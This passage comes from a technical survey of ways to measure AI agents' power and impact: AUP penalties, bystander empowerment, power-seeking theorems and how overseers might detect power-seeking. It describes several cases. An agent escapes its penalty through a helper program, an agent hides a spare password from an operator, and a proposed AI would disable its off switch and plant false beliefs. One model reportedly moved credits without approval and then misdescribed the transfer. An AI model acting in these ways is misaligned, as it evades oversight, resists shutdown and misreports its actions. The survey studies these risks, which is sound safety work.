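An agent can get around a penalty on changes in its own attainable utility by building a helper whose power the penalty doesn't measure. Suppose the maintenance agent, still in the user account, can start a separate program that has administrator access and carries out the agent's administrator requests one step late. The agent's attainable utilities are then 8.10, 7.29 and 7.29, the same as if it had done nothing, so the penalty is zero. But the program can set any of the 16 configurations and is not penalised itself.

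One reply is to count every process the agent starts as part of the agent, as with the copy on the rented server. The agent and the program together can then reach every configuration as quickly as an administrator can, and the penalty for starting the program is 0.048 points, the same as for logging in.

Nayebi (2025) offers another reply in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which requires any program the agent starts to have the same objectives as the agent. The proposal ranks five objectives: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the task never outweighs the other four. Low impact is a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole state. The theorems allow for small errors in learning, but they assume that the agent's programs do inherit the objectives.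 Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that has been tampered with will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Neither reply covers the technician who acts on the agent's emails, because the agent didn't create him and can't pass its objectives on to him.

### Whose abilities the penalty protects

AUP preserves what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of both AUP and the future-tasks method. The usual reply, that people and agents share an environment and so both lose a broken vase, works for damage that nobody can repair. But an administrator agent that can delete and restore the operators' logins at will loses almost no attainable utility by deleting them, while the operators can no longer do anything on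 the server. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that effects far from the agent may not change its own attainable utility.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead adds other agents' expected rewards, multiplied by a "caring" weight, to the agent's own. In one of its grids, two agents each need the same key to build a box. With a weight of zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, and the second fails and scores −123. If the first agent returns the key, the scores are −25 and −33. Returning it lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 (about 0.011) is enough for the first agent to return it. Above a weight of 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first.

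The method requires information about what the others might want, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to get it. AUP avoids this problem by using random goals, but those goals measure only what the agent itself could do.

### Useful work that the penalty blocks

Much useful work changes what an agent can attain. Suppose the maintenance agent's job is to put the server into the patched configuration, which is permanent and slow, so the other two auxiliary goals become worthless. The value of "patched" rises from 8.10 to 9.00, and the other two each fall from 7.29 to 0. The scaled penalty is 15.48 / 22.68 = 0.68, so the agent loses 0.46 points for finishing the job, almost ten times as much as for logging in as administrator. Lowering λ makes the job worthwhile, but also reduces the penalty for the login. In SafeLife, agents with a high λ stopped moving.

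Choosing the auxiliary goals more carefully could help. Turner and colleagues suggest first training an agent on simple tasks, such as handling vases and cleaning, and then using what it learned as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. The penalty would then apply mainly to changes that affect vases or cleanliness. This loses some of the advantage of random goals, since someone has to choose what to protect.

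Another option is to change whether the limit or the task takes priority. A method by Saisubramanian and colleagues puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can within an allowed loss of performance. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses this, so the system pursues its own objective only through actions that are acceptable to the people they affect. Putting the task first suits a robot that might scratch the furniture, but for an agent with administrator access the limit should come first, even if some jobs then have to wait for a person. Turner and colleagues warn that if the penalty lowers performance, developers may be tempted to weaken it to stay competitive.

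## Measuring the power that other people keep or lose

If an administrator agent deletes the operators' logins but can restore them at will, its own empowerment stays at 4 bits, while the operators, who could set 4 configurations themselves, drop from 2 bits to 0. The agent's empowerment can also rise without anyone losing power. If the company adds a second server that both the agent and the operators can run, the agent goes from 4 bits to 8 and the operators from 2 to 4. An alarm based on the agent's empowerment would miss the harmful case and go off in the harmless one, so an overseer needs to measure the people's empowerment separately.

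### When one agent's gain is another's loss

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, written by Stavrianos in a project that Turner supervised, defines a player's POWER as the best result the player could get, averaged over its possible goals, while everyone else goes on acting as they do now. The paper proves that even in a contest that only one side can win, the two sides' POWER adds up to a fixed amount only in a special case. Outside that case, one side's POWER can't be found by subtracting the other's from a fixed total.

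Suppose the maintenance agent hides a spare password on one of two disks, and the operator has time to check only one. The agent scores 1 if the password survives, and the operator scores 1 if it doesn't.

| What they do | Agent's POWER | Operator's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always uses disk 1, operator always checks disk 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent tosses a coin, operator always checks disk 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
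| Both toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the total is 2 although only one point is available, because the operator could win by checking the other disk. Stavrianos proves that the total is never below the fixed sum of the scores, and equals it only when everyone already responds as well as possible to everyone else (a Nash equilibrium). One commenter found this obvious, but Turner replied that he had first guessed that the total never changes.

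The change from the first row to the second matters most to an overseer. The agent became harder to predict and the operator lost half of his POWER, but the agent's own measured POWER stayed the same.

Operators and agents usually agree on some things, so Harris varied how far their goals agree. In his experiments, one human and one AI move on a 3-by-3 grid. The human learns to pursue each goal as if the AI moved at random. The AI then learns the best way to pursue its own goals around the human, who doesn't adapt. When both always had the same goal, their POWER was identical in all 81 combinations of positions, and the human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914). When their goals were independent, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended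 to be bad for the other. The correlation reached zero only when they shared a goal about 20% of the time.

The conflict came from the way Harris drew the goals, which attach a random reward to every combination of the two positions, so the human nearly always cared where the AI stood. Blocking played no part, because the human and the AI could pass through each other. A human who cared only about her own position would have lost nothing, so −0.5 is not a general estimate of how much people and AI systems conflict.

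Physical links can cause conflict between agents even when each acts only to raise its own empowerment. Shah and colleagues joined two simulated pendulums with an elastic tendon and had each one maximize its empowerment over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum swung upright and held the weaker one back. With similar motors, both could stand upright, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When the right pendulum acted to raise the left one's empowerment instead of its own, the left one stood up even though its motor was too weak to lift it alone.

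Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training a team of agents only for its task reward can concentrate power in one member, whose failure would then ruin the result for all. They propose penalising that concentration.

### The loss to a bystander

Many assistants work for one person in a space that others share. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call one of these other people a bystander and define

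loss = bystander's effective empowerment under a reference assistant − bystander's effective empowerment under the trained assistant

Each term adds up readings over a whole run, with later readings counting for less. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. If a colleague could choose among 4 rooms under the reference assistant but only 2 under the trained one, the colleague's loss of power at that moment is 1 bit.

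Relative reachability would also detect rooms that the colleague can no longer get. But suppose the assistant books him a random room each day and ignores his requests. He could still end up in any room, but his choices have no effect on which one he gets, so his effective empowerment is zero. Yang and colleagues see detecting this lack of control as the main advantage of their measure.

They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes 10 more trade-offs than the reference would, each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and its other actions restore at most 1.5 bits. The bystander then ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it can't predict which assistants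 will make such trade-offs.

### Disempower-Grid

To find out how often losses occur, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of 5-by-5 grids with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, score a point there and then get a new goal. The layout generator blocks the user in with boxes so that the assistant has something to do.

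The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained assistants on two objectives, raising the user's empowerment and helping the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective includes the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
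|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for assistants that could only move adjacent boxes, but it made a large difference for the others. Greater capability didn't always raise the share, which fell from 56% to 31% under the empowerment objective when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to free the user, so it depends less on those that obstruct the bystander.

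The ability to freeze people had opposite effects under the two objectives. An assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander when he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it treated these movements as interference, and that there is less to gain from stopping the bystander under the empowerment objective because the calculation already assumes he moves at random.

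In the layouts with the largest losses, the assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them back moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. One that could also pull built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. Another could have moved the box that trapped the bystander in a corner but never did, because the user's goals never appeared there.

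Whether that last case counts as a loss depends on the baseline. The reference assistant acts at random, so it eventually moves the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the trained one took nothing from a bystander who started out trapped. An overseer who wants to distinguish harm from failure to help should make both comparisons.

The shares need careful interpretation because, by the definition, any loss above zero counts, however small. If Yang and colleagues applied it that way, an assistant with no systematic effect would show a loss in about half of the layouts, and most of the figures between 43% and 61% are within the margin of error of one half. The 96% figure is clear evidence of a systematic loss. The 27% and 31% figures suggest that sufficiently capable assistants trained to raise the user's empowerment usually leave the bystander no worse off than random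 help would.

The experiments also measure something narrower than the definition. For each move the bystander could make, the program simulates three steps in which everyone else, including the assistant, acts at random. It then computes how much information the bystander's first move gives about where he ends up. This measure reflects changes the assistant has already made to the grid, but not that the assistant is about to block his next step. Applying the definition literally would not have worked, because a bystander who always takes the shortest path hardly varies his actions and so has almost no effective empowerment to lose.

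As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts. The ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of them, and the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander scored more points, but the user scored fewer. To use this objective, someone has to decide how much weight each person gets, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

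### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an assistant help a person whose goal it doesn't know by raising her empowerment. The method adds the person's empowerment, times a weight, to whatever other reward the assistant has. In the first test, blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. They are too heavy for her to move, but the assistant can move them.

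| Assistant, with the person trapped in the centre | Success | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring a person's goal is faster than raising her empowerment when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. When the inference fails, the assistant has usually put a block on the square she wants. She then waits beside it, which gives the assistant no new information, and neither makes progress. An assistant that raised her empowerment would have moved the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

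For a lunar-landing game with real players, Du and colleagues needed a faster calculation, so they replaced empowerment with the variance of simulated final states. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and players landed successfully more often. Du and colleagues acknowledge that variance indicates control only if noise is low and equal everywhere. Gusts of wind would raise the variance without giving the pilot any more control.

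In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues replaced the variance with effective empowerment, estimated with the contrastive method. They found that it could give a lower bound on the person's reward. Song and colleagues later adapted this result for language model agents. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* notes that assistants of this kind had mostly worked in simple grids and game-like environments, and applies the idea to programming with a method called Empower.

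Empower trains an assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. It takes a program that a person wrote, cuts it at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text after the cut. The assistant is trained on the longest stretch of that text, starting at the cut, whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/4 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The product is 0.77 after three words and 0.23 after four, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the person.

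In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. The study is small, but a preference that strong would come up by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. On hard coding problems, a simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with a baseline trained on ordinary examples.

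Empower needs no feedback from users, only text they have written, and it never measures their empowerment. It assumes that people don't mind giving up predictable choices, which seems reasonable for boilerplate code but less so for, say, routine payment approvals. Like the other assistants here, it accounts only for the person it works for. A suggestion that speeds up one developer could break a colleague's work without affecting the training signal.

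### Combining many people's power

If an AI simply added up everyone's bits, a large enough gain for one person would outweigh another's loss of everything. Heitzig and Potham wanted to protect each person's last bit of power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* they start from the goal-attainment power I of each person and derive the combined power

P = −log2 of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I)

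The number ξ, which must be above 0, sets the aversion to inequality. Among the axioms behind the formula, one requires P to rise when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the stronger one doesn't end up the weaker. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person to the group changes nothing. For two people and ξ = 1:

| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | Combined power P |
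|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00 |

The extra power in the last row barely changes the sum, because the person with no power dominates it. Heitzig and Potham prove that if several people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others cannot make up for the loss, however large they are. This protects a person against the interests of one other person at ξ = 1 and of seven others at ξ = 3. They grant that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

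P also falls as a group grows. For example, P is 2 for one person with 2 bits but 1 for two people with 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, to arise in very large settings.

They combine P over time and over uncertain futures in a similar way, so a steady level scores better than one with deep dips, and a certain result scores better than a gamble. The AI then chooses actions with higher long-term scores more often, but does not always choose the highest-scoring one, in case the score is wrong. In one of their examples, where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount rate is 0.99, the AI would probably ask for one confirmation before obeying.

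They concede several less welcome effects:

- The AI would probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help.
- It would usually allow people to pause it, but not if they were too likely to do so or depended on it too much.
- It might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs led them to cooperate better.
- It might gain more power than it gives, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

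Heitzig and Potham reply that it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise combined human power as measured. That defence depends on how good the measure and the AI's model of people are, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing. The condition on pausing is the most troubling, because the more useful the AI becomes, the weaker its reason to let people pause it. An overseer couldn't easily tell an AI that blocks its off switch for people's sake from one that does so for its own. The predictions come from stylised models and informal argument, and have not yet been tested in experiments.

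### A bound from users' logs

Calculating combined power requires a model of how people would pursue every goal. A company with a deployed system has logs instead, and can apply the satisfaction bound of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues to those logs. This is the bound for an agent with assigned tasks, except that users' own goals replace the tasks, so it gives a lower bound on users' empowerment over the session.

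If users have 8 equally likely goals and each outcome satisfies exactly one of them, a session would satisfy a randomly chosen goal one time in eight.

| Share of users who get what they wanted | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 12.5% | 0.00 |
| 0% | 0.19 |

If the success rate falls from 90% to 50%, the bound falls from 2.25 bits to 0.60. With 100 sessions, the success rate is accurate to about 5 percentage points either way, which puts the 0.60 figure between roughly 0.46 and 0.74 bits, so a company would notice the drop quickly.

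When the success rate falls below 12.5%, the bound rises again, because a system that reliably denies users what they want also reveals what they want. The bound can also fall when users have lost nothing. If each outcome came to satisfy 4 of the 8 goals and success stayed at 90%, the bound would drop to 0.53 bits, because each outcome would give less information about which goal the user had. An overseer should therefore look at the success rate and the number of goals per outcome as well as the bound. A fall in the lower bound is only a warning, since the true value may not have changed.

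For this calculation, someone has to divide the logs into sessions with one goal each, then record which goal from a fixed list the user had and which goals on the list the session satisfied. If a goal is a pattern in logged events, such as "the file reached the customer before noon", a program can check whether a session satisfied it. The user's goal is harder to record. Asking the user before the session starts is best, because inferring the goal from the outcome will count too many successes. The goals must also be equally likely, so a company would have to sample the same number of sessions for each.

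Even good labels miss people who have stopped trying. If operators learn that the system never grants a certain request, they may stop making it, and the success rate then rises even though they have lost an option. Comparing the mix of goals with that of an earlier period would help detect this.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound for monitoring but not for training, because rewarding a system for its score on a measure makes the measure unreliable. An assistant trained this way could, for instance, steer users towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

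## What a rise in measured power says about an agent's goals

Suppose an overseer finds that the maintenance agent's empowerment has risen from 2 bits to 4 because it opened the administrator account. The operators have lost nothing so far, but the overseer wants to know whether the agent is seeking power. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent's abilities don't reveal what it wants. But if survival and resources help with most goals, as Bostrom and Omohundro argued, we can expect an agent to pursue them whichever of those goals it has.

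If nearly every goal favours gaining power, harmless agents will gain it as well as harmful ones. This is a reason to doubt that a rise in measured power reveals much about an agent's goals.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The main result of Turner and colleagues is that a choice that leaves an agent with all the options of another choice, plus some more, is optimal for most reward functions. Being switched off leaves only one option, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

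The precise version describes an option by how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. A branch of the environment "contains a copy" of another if we can swap states in pairs so that every option in the smaller branch becomes an option in the larger one. For example, suppose the agent can log in to one of two servers and can't switch afterward. The first has 4 permanent configurations and the second has 16. If we swap the first server's 4 configurations with any 4 on the second, and swap the two login states, every option on the first server becomes an option on the second.

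Suppose also that the agent can reach the two branches only through this one decision. Then for every discount rate and every probability distribution over reward functions,

rearrangements that favour the larger branch ≥ rearrangements that favour the smaller branch

A rearrangement assigns the same rewards to different states. It favours a branch if, under the new assignment, entering that branch is more likely to be optimal than entering the other. At least as many rearrangements favour the larger branch as the smaller one. The reverse inequality fails if the larger branch has an extra option that is best for some reward function. If the agent can't return to the decision after entering the smaller branch, the inequality also holds for the two branches' POWER, which is how well the agent could do on average across goals.

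The proof pairs up reward functions. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller branch best, swapping the states gives one that makes the larger branch best. Each of these reward functions has a different partner, so at least as many reward functions make the larger branch best as make the smaller branch best.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show the count for a position in the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Three different rewards can be handed to the three outcomes in six ways:

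| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six favour going right. Any other three different numbers would give the same count.

Exact copies are rare because the two branches must also match in timing. Turner and colleagues therefore add a result for a discount rate of 1, where only where the agent ends up matters. Suppose the maintenance agent can either switch itself off for good or open the administrator account and choose among its 16 permanent configurations. If 17 different rewards are assigned to these 17 outcomes, "off" gets the highest reward in one out of every 17 possible arrangements. In the other 94%, opening the administrator account is the better choice.

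More generally, an optimal agent with this long view tends not to end up in any one particular state if it could stay in at least two others. This is harmless for most states. A robot tends not to stay forever on one particular spot of the floor, but it may still pass over it. But an agent can't leave the off state, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends not to enter it at all.

The theorems rest on five assumptions:

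- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in;
- the agent follows an optimal policy;
- its goal is a reward attached to states;
- the environment has the required symmetry, which irregular chance events can spoil;
- every rearrangement counts equally.

The last assumption matters most for an overseer. Suppose developers train the agent so that, with probability q, its only goal is to be off, and otherwise its rewards are random. Switching off is the more likely choice once q exceeds 47%. The theorem still holds, because there are 16 mirror-image distributions that favour one of the configurations instead. It is based on the number of distributions, 16 against the one the developers aimed for, and not on how likely training is to produce each. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add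 that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

### Learners and other imperfect agents

Turner and Tadepalli show that a similar result holds even for agents that aren't optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. They call the procedure retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the setting turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. Most settings then lead to B. If n rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, the settings that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least n to 1. For an agent that picks whichever of the 17 outcomes has the highest reward, the ratio is 16 to 1.

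Many procedures qualify, including a simple learning program that tries each option a number of times and then sticks with the one that gave the most reward. A program that always switches itself off, whatever its reward, does not qualify.

The set of goals the procedure can be retargeted towards also matters. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five first moves. Suppose four of them lead to death. A program rewarded for particular moves will choose one of those four under most reward settings, because they outnumber the safe one. A program rewarded for final outcomes will usually choose the safe move, because most outcomes can be reached only through it.

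Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the game's first room, so no reward for things outside can lead it to leave. A better explorer that reaches three more rooms can find a sword there as well as the key in the first room. It can stay in the first room if the key is worth more, and it leaves to get the sword if we swap the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that real-world agents will likewise have to become quite capable before most rewards lead them to seek power. An agent that can do whatever job its operators describe is retargetable in this sense, whether they describe it with a reward function or a written instruction.

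### When the more powerful choice is rarely the best one

One might think that the theorems are true by definition, since POWER is the ability to achieve goals. But Turner includes a counterexample in his thesis, in which an action leads to more POWER and yet is optimal for fewer goals. Here is a version with the maintenance agent, which takes a long view and has three configurations to choose from:

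- from its starting state it can set A or B;
- from A it can stay or move to B;
- from B it can stay or move to C, which is permanent.

If the agent sets A, it can still settle in any of the three configurations, so with uniform rewards its POWER is 3/4. If it sets B, it can no longer reach A, and its POWER is 2/3. Setting A is therefore the power-seeking action, but it is the best first step only if A has the highest reward, which is true for one goal in three. For the other two, the agent does better by going straight to B, because stopping at A would only spend a step in a worse configuration.

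The two measures rank A and B differently because POWER averages over reward functions, while the other figure counts how many reward functions favour each option. An agent that skips A when A is best loses an average of 1/4 of a point per step, forever. An agent that stops at A needlessly loses only part of one step's reward. The first mistake is rarer but loses far more reward, so the average is higher for A even though most reward functions favour B.

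An overseer can't infer from the size of a rise in POWER how many goals favour it. Turner and colleagues point out that the size and the number of goals do agree at a fork where an irreversible choice leads to one of two sets of final outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The choice between being off and being an administrator is such a fork.

### What the critics dispute

The first of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they concern the wrong claim. An agent may avoid shutdown only to go on drinking green tea or saving whales, without wanting to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues have indeed only conjectured, not proved, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But an overseer has reason to worry even without a catastrophe, because if an agent resists being switched off, nobody can correct it when it misbehaves, whatever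 it wants.

His second objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If a Dreamland of 1,000 states replaced the maintenance agent's off state, it would contain 1,000 of the 1,016 final outcomes, and over 98% of rearrangements would favour entering it. An agent would surely see all that sheep-counting as one outcome; otherwise we could pacify most agents by building them a Dreamland. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including in the case of shutdown.

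This objection also applies to the measures, as the example of the user account's ten cosmetic settings showed. In both cases the count is only as reliable as the description of the states. It seems reasonable to trust it for 16 server configurations that differ in ways people care about, but not for 1,000 kinds of sheep.

The third objection is that rearranged goals have no influence on an actual agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do creates more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, a system trained on good data might reliably learn not to harm people, however many harmful outcomes are possible.

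This is the strongest of the three. It shows that the theorems can't replace evidence about training, but not that training works. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to infect all living people with tumours for research. A system with bad goals would also have reason to give that answer, as his own remark about concealed plans implies.

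In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the most doubtful premise of the critics' opponents, that an agent's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desire for each possible way the world could go is drawn independently, with the same average and a symmetric spread. He proves that in any single decision between two options with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the 94% above, which depends on the agent making the later choice herself. If chance picks one of the 16 configurations, Sia is as likely to prefer being off as staying on, but if she picks the configuration herself, she has 16 chances to find one she prefers to being off. Gallow accordingly finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later.

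He finds two other biases, one towards preserving one's desires and one towards leaving less to chance. The second can work against survival, since a novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by living than by dying. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive improvement.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would help an agent from what it will pursue, but he emphasizes the drawbacks of trying to get it rather than the agent's scruples. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources delays the delivery. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override disadvantages an agent whatever its goal, so the argument needs no assumption about random desires. The paper still accepts Gallow's point that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown size.

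Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He measures power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If its set extends beyond the other's in every direction, practically every agent will choose it and accept some loss or risk to get there.

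The administrator account is a case of the first kind, because its 16 configurations include the user account's 4. For a quarter of random goals, the best configuration is one the user account already allows. An agent with one of these goals gains nothing from the administrator account, so it would take no risk to get it. An agent with any other goal would take some risk.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can always predict such choices. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with anything except one bad outcome prefers the first position, where it can avoid that outcome with probability 1 rather than 5/6. An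 agent that cares about only one good outcome prefers the second, where it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 rather than 1/3. With uniform rewards, POWER is 0.6 for both positions.

Predictions of power-seeking improve when absolute power is within reach, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent can do better than that. They are weakest where many agents hold each other in check and grabbing power is dangerous. Tarsney doesn't argue that real systems will have random goals, but he thinks even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming.

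Turner himself has come to doubt that the theorems are relevant to trained systems. In his May 2022 thesis, he wrote that they suggest an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. That same year, he and Tadepalli noted that a system trained with a reward function may not end up pursuing that reward. Reward changes the network during training, but this does not by itself determine what the network does in new situations. Turner has since written that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, though he still finds the theorems interesting when applied to the goals a system represents internally.

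If he is right, the rearrangements that matter are of goals that training produces, and nobody knows how those goals are distributed. The theorems then give a default expectation that evidence about a particular system can overturn. This default still helps in judging a measurement, because it suggests how little some readings can reveal.

### Why a rise barely separates harmful from harmless agents

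We learn almost nothing about an agent's goal when it makes a choice that nearly every goal favours. Suppose all 17 final outcomes are equally likely to be the agent's favourite. If it opens the administrator account, we can rule out only one of the 17 goals, which gives us 0.09 bits of information. We would gain log2 17 = 4.1 bits if it switched itself off, because that would tell us exactly which outcome it wanted.

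A rise in measured power is also weak evidence that an agent is harmful if most harmless agents show one too. Suppose 1% of agents are harmful, and that 90% of harmful agents and 85% of harmless ones raise their measured power in some period. Out of 10,000 agents, 90 harmful and 8,415 harmless ones show a rise. The chance that an agent with a rise is harmful is therefore 90 / 8,505 = 1.06%, up from 1%. For an agent with no rise, the chance falls only to 0.67%.

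How much a rise should increase suspicion depends on the ratio of the two rates, called the likelihood ratio, which is 0.90 / 0.85 = 1.06. An overseer would need a ratio of 99 to raise a 1% suspicion to 50%, which would take 81 independent rises in a row. Several rises in one agent are rarely independent, since the same job may require all of them.

Even an exact measurement of the agent's empowerment would leave the overseer with a ratio of 1.06, because the two kinds of agent behave alike in this respect. The rise still matters for safety, because an administrator with a 1% chance of being harmful can do more damage than a user with the same chance. The overseer may therefore want to restrict the account without having learned anything about the agent's motives.

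### A rise beyond what the task requires

Gallow's milk errand suggests that power beyond what the job needs is a better signal. An agent that wants only to finish a short job has no use for such power, and acquiring it takes time. Suppose the maintenance agent's job is to install a patch, which the user account allows. The job accounts for 2 of the 4 bits measured, leaving an excess of 2 to explain. If the job were to repair something that only an administrator can reach, the same reading would leave no excess.

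Here is how such an excess could change the suspicion, again starting from 1%. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Harmful agents that show it | Harmless agents that show it | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise | 90% | 85% | 1.06% |
| Rise beyond the task | 30% | 1% | 23% |
| Rise beyond the task, careless agents | 30% | 15% | 2.0% |

The second row is much more informative than the first, even though it catches only a third as many harmful agents. The third row shows how easily that advantage disappears. Harmless agents may take more than they need out of habit or poor judgement, and the test that Parkinson and colleagues cite suggests that many language model agents often choose needlessly powerful tools. If harmless agents took more than they needed as often as harmful ones, doing so would not be evidence of motive.

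Whether an agent gives something up to gain power can help to distinguish carelessness from pursuit. An agent may open the administrator account because the command was there, but it is less likely to delay the patch by an hour, or risk losing its user account, for access it doesn't value. Tarsney's result gives a reason to look for such sacrifices, since agents that gain nothing from extra power will not give anything up for it. An overseer could therefore record the size of each rise and what the agent sacrificed for it, for example by taking extra steps or missing a deadline. A confused agent also wastes steps, so a single detour is weak evidence of pursuit.

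Some jobs have no clear limit. If an agent must keep a server running for years, almost any extra access might help one day, and so might preventing anyone from switching the agent off. The theorems apply most strongly to jobs like this, where the agent plans far ahead and much depends on the final outcome. A loyal agent and a harmful one may then acquire the same things. The operators can make the excess measurable again by splitting the job into short tasks and writing down the access each one needs before it starts.

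A harmful agent that expects this check can also stay within the limits of its task until an opportunity is worth taking. In the second row of the table, an agent with no excess still has a 0.7% chance of being harmful, so finding no excess lowers the initial probability of harm by less than a third. Operators can more easily find out how often harmless agents exceed their tasks, by giving ordinary jobs to systems they have good reason to trust and counting how many do so.

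## Testing the measures against known cases of dangerous acquisition

Suppose the company sets an alarm to go off whenever the maintenance agent's empowerment rises by 2 bits. To find out how good the alarm is, someone has to test it on runs with known outcomes, some in which the agent took access, money or influence without permission and the rest in which it stayed within its task.

### What a validation needs

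Before any run, someone has to list the access each task permits, so that any gain outside the list counts as unauthorised and nobody has to guess at the agent's motives. A program should label each gain by checking what changed on the server, since the agent's own account may be wrong. For example, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash moved another team's credits without approval and then called this a "finance-approved credit transfer".

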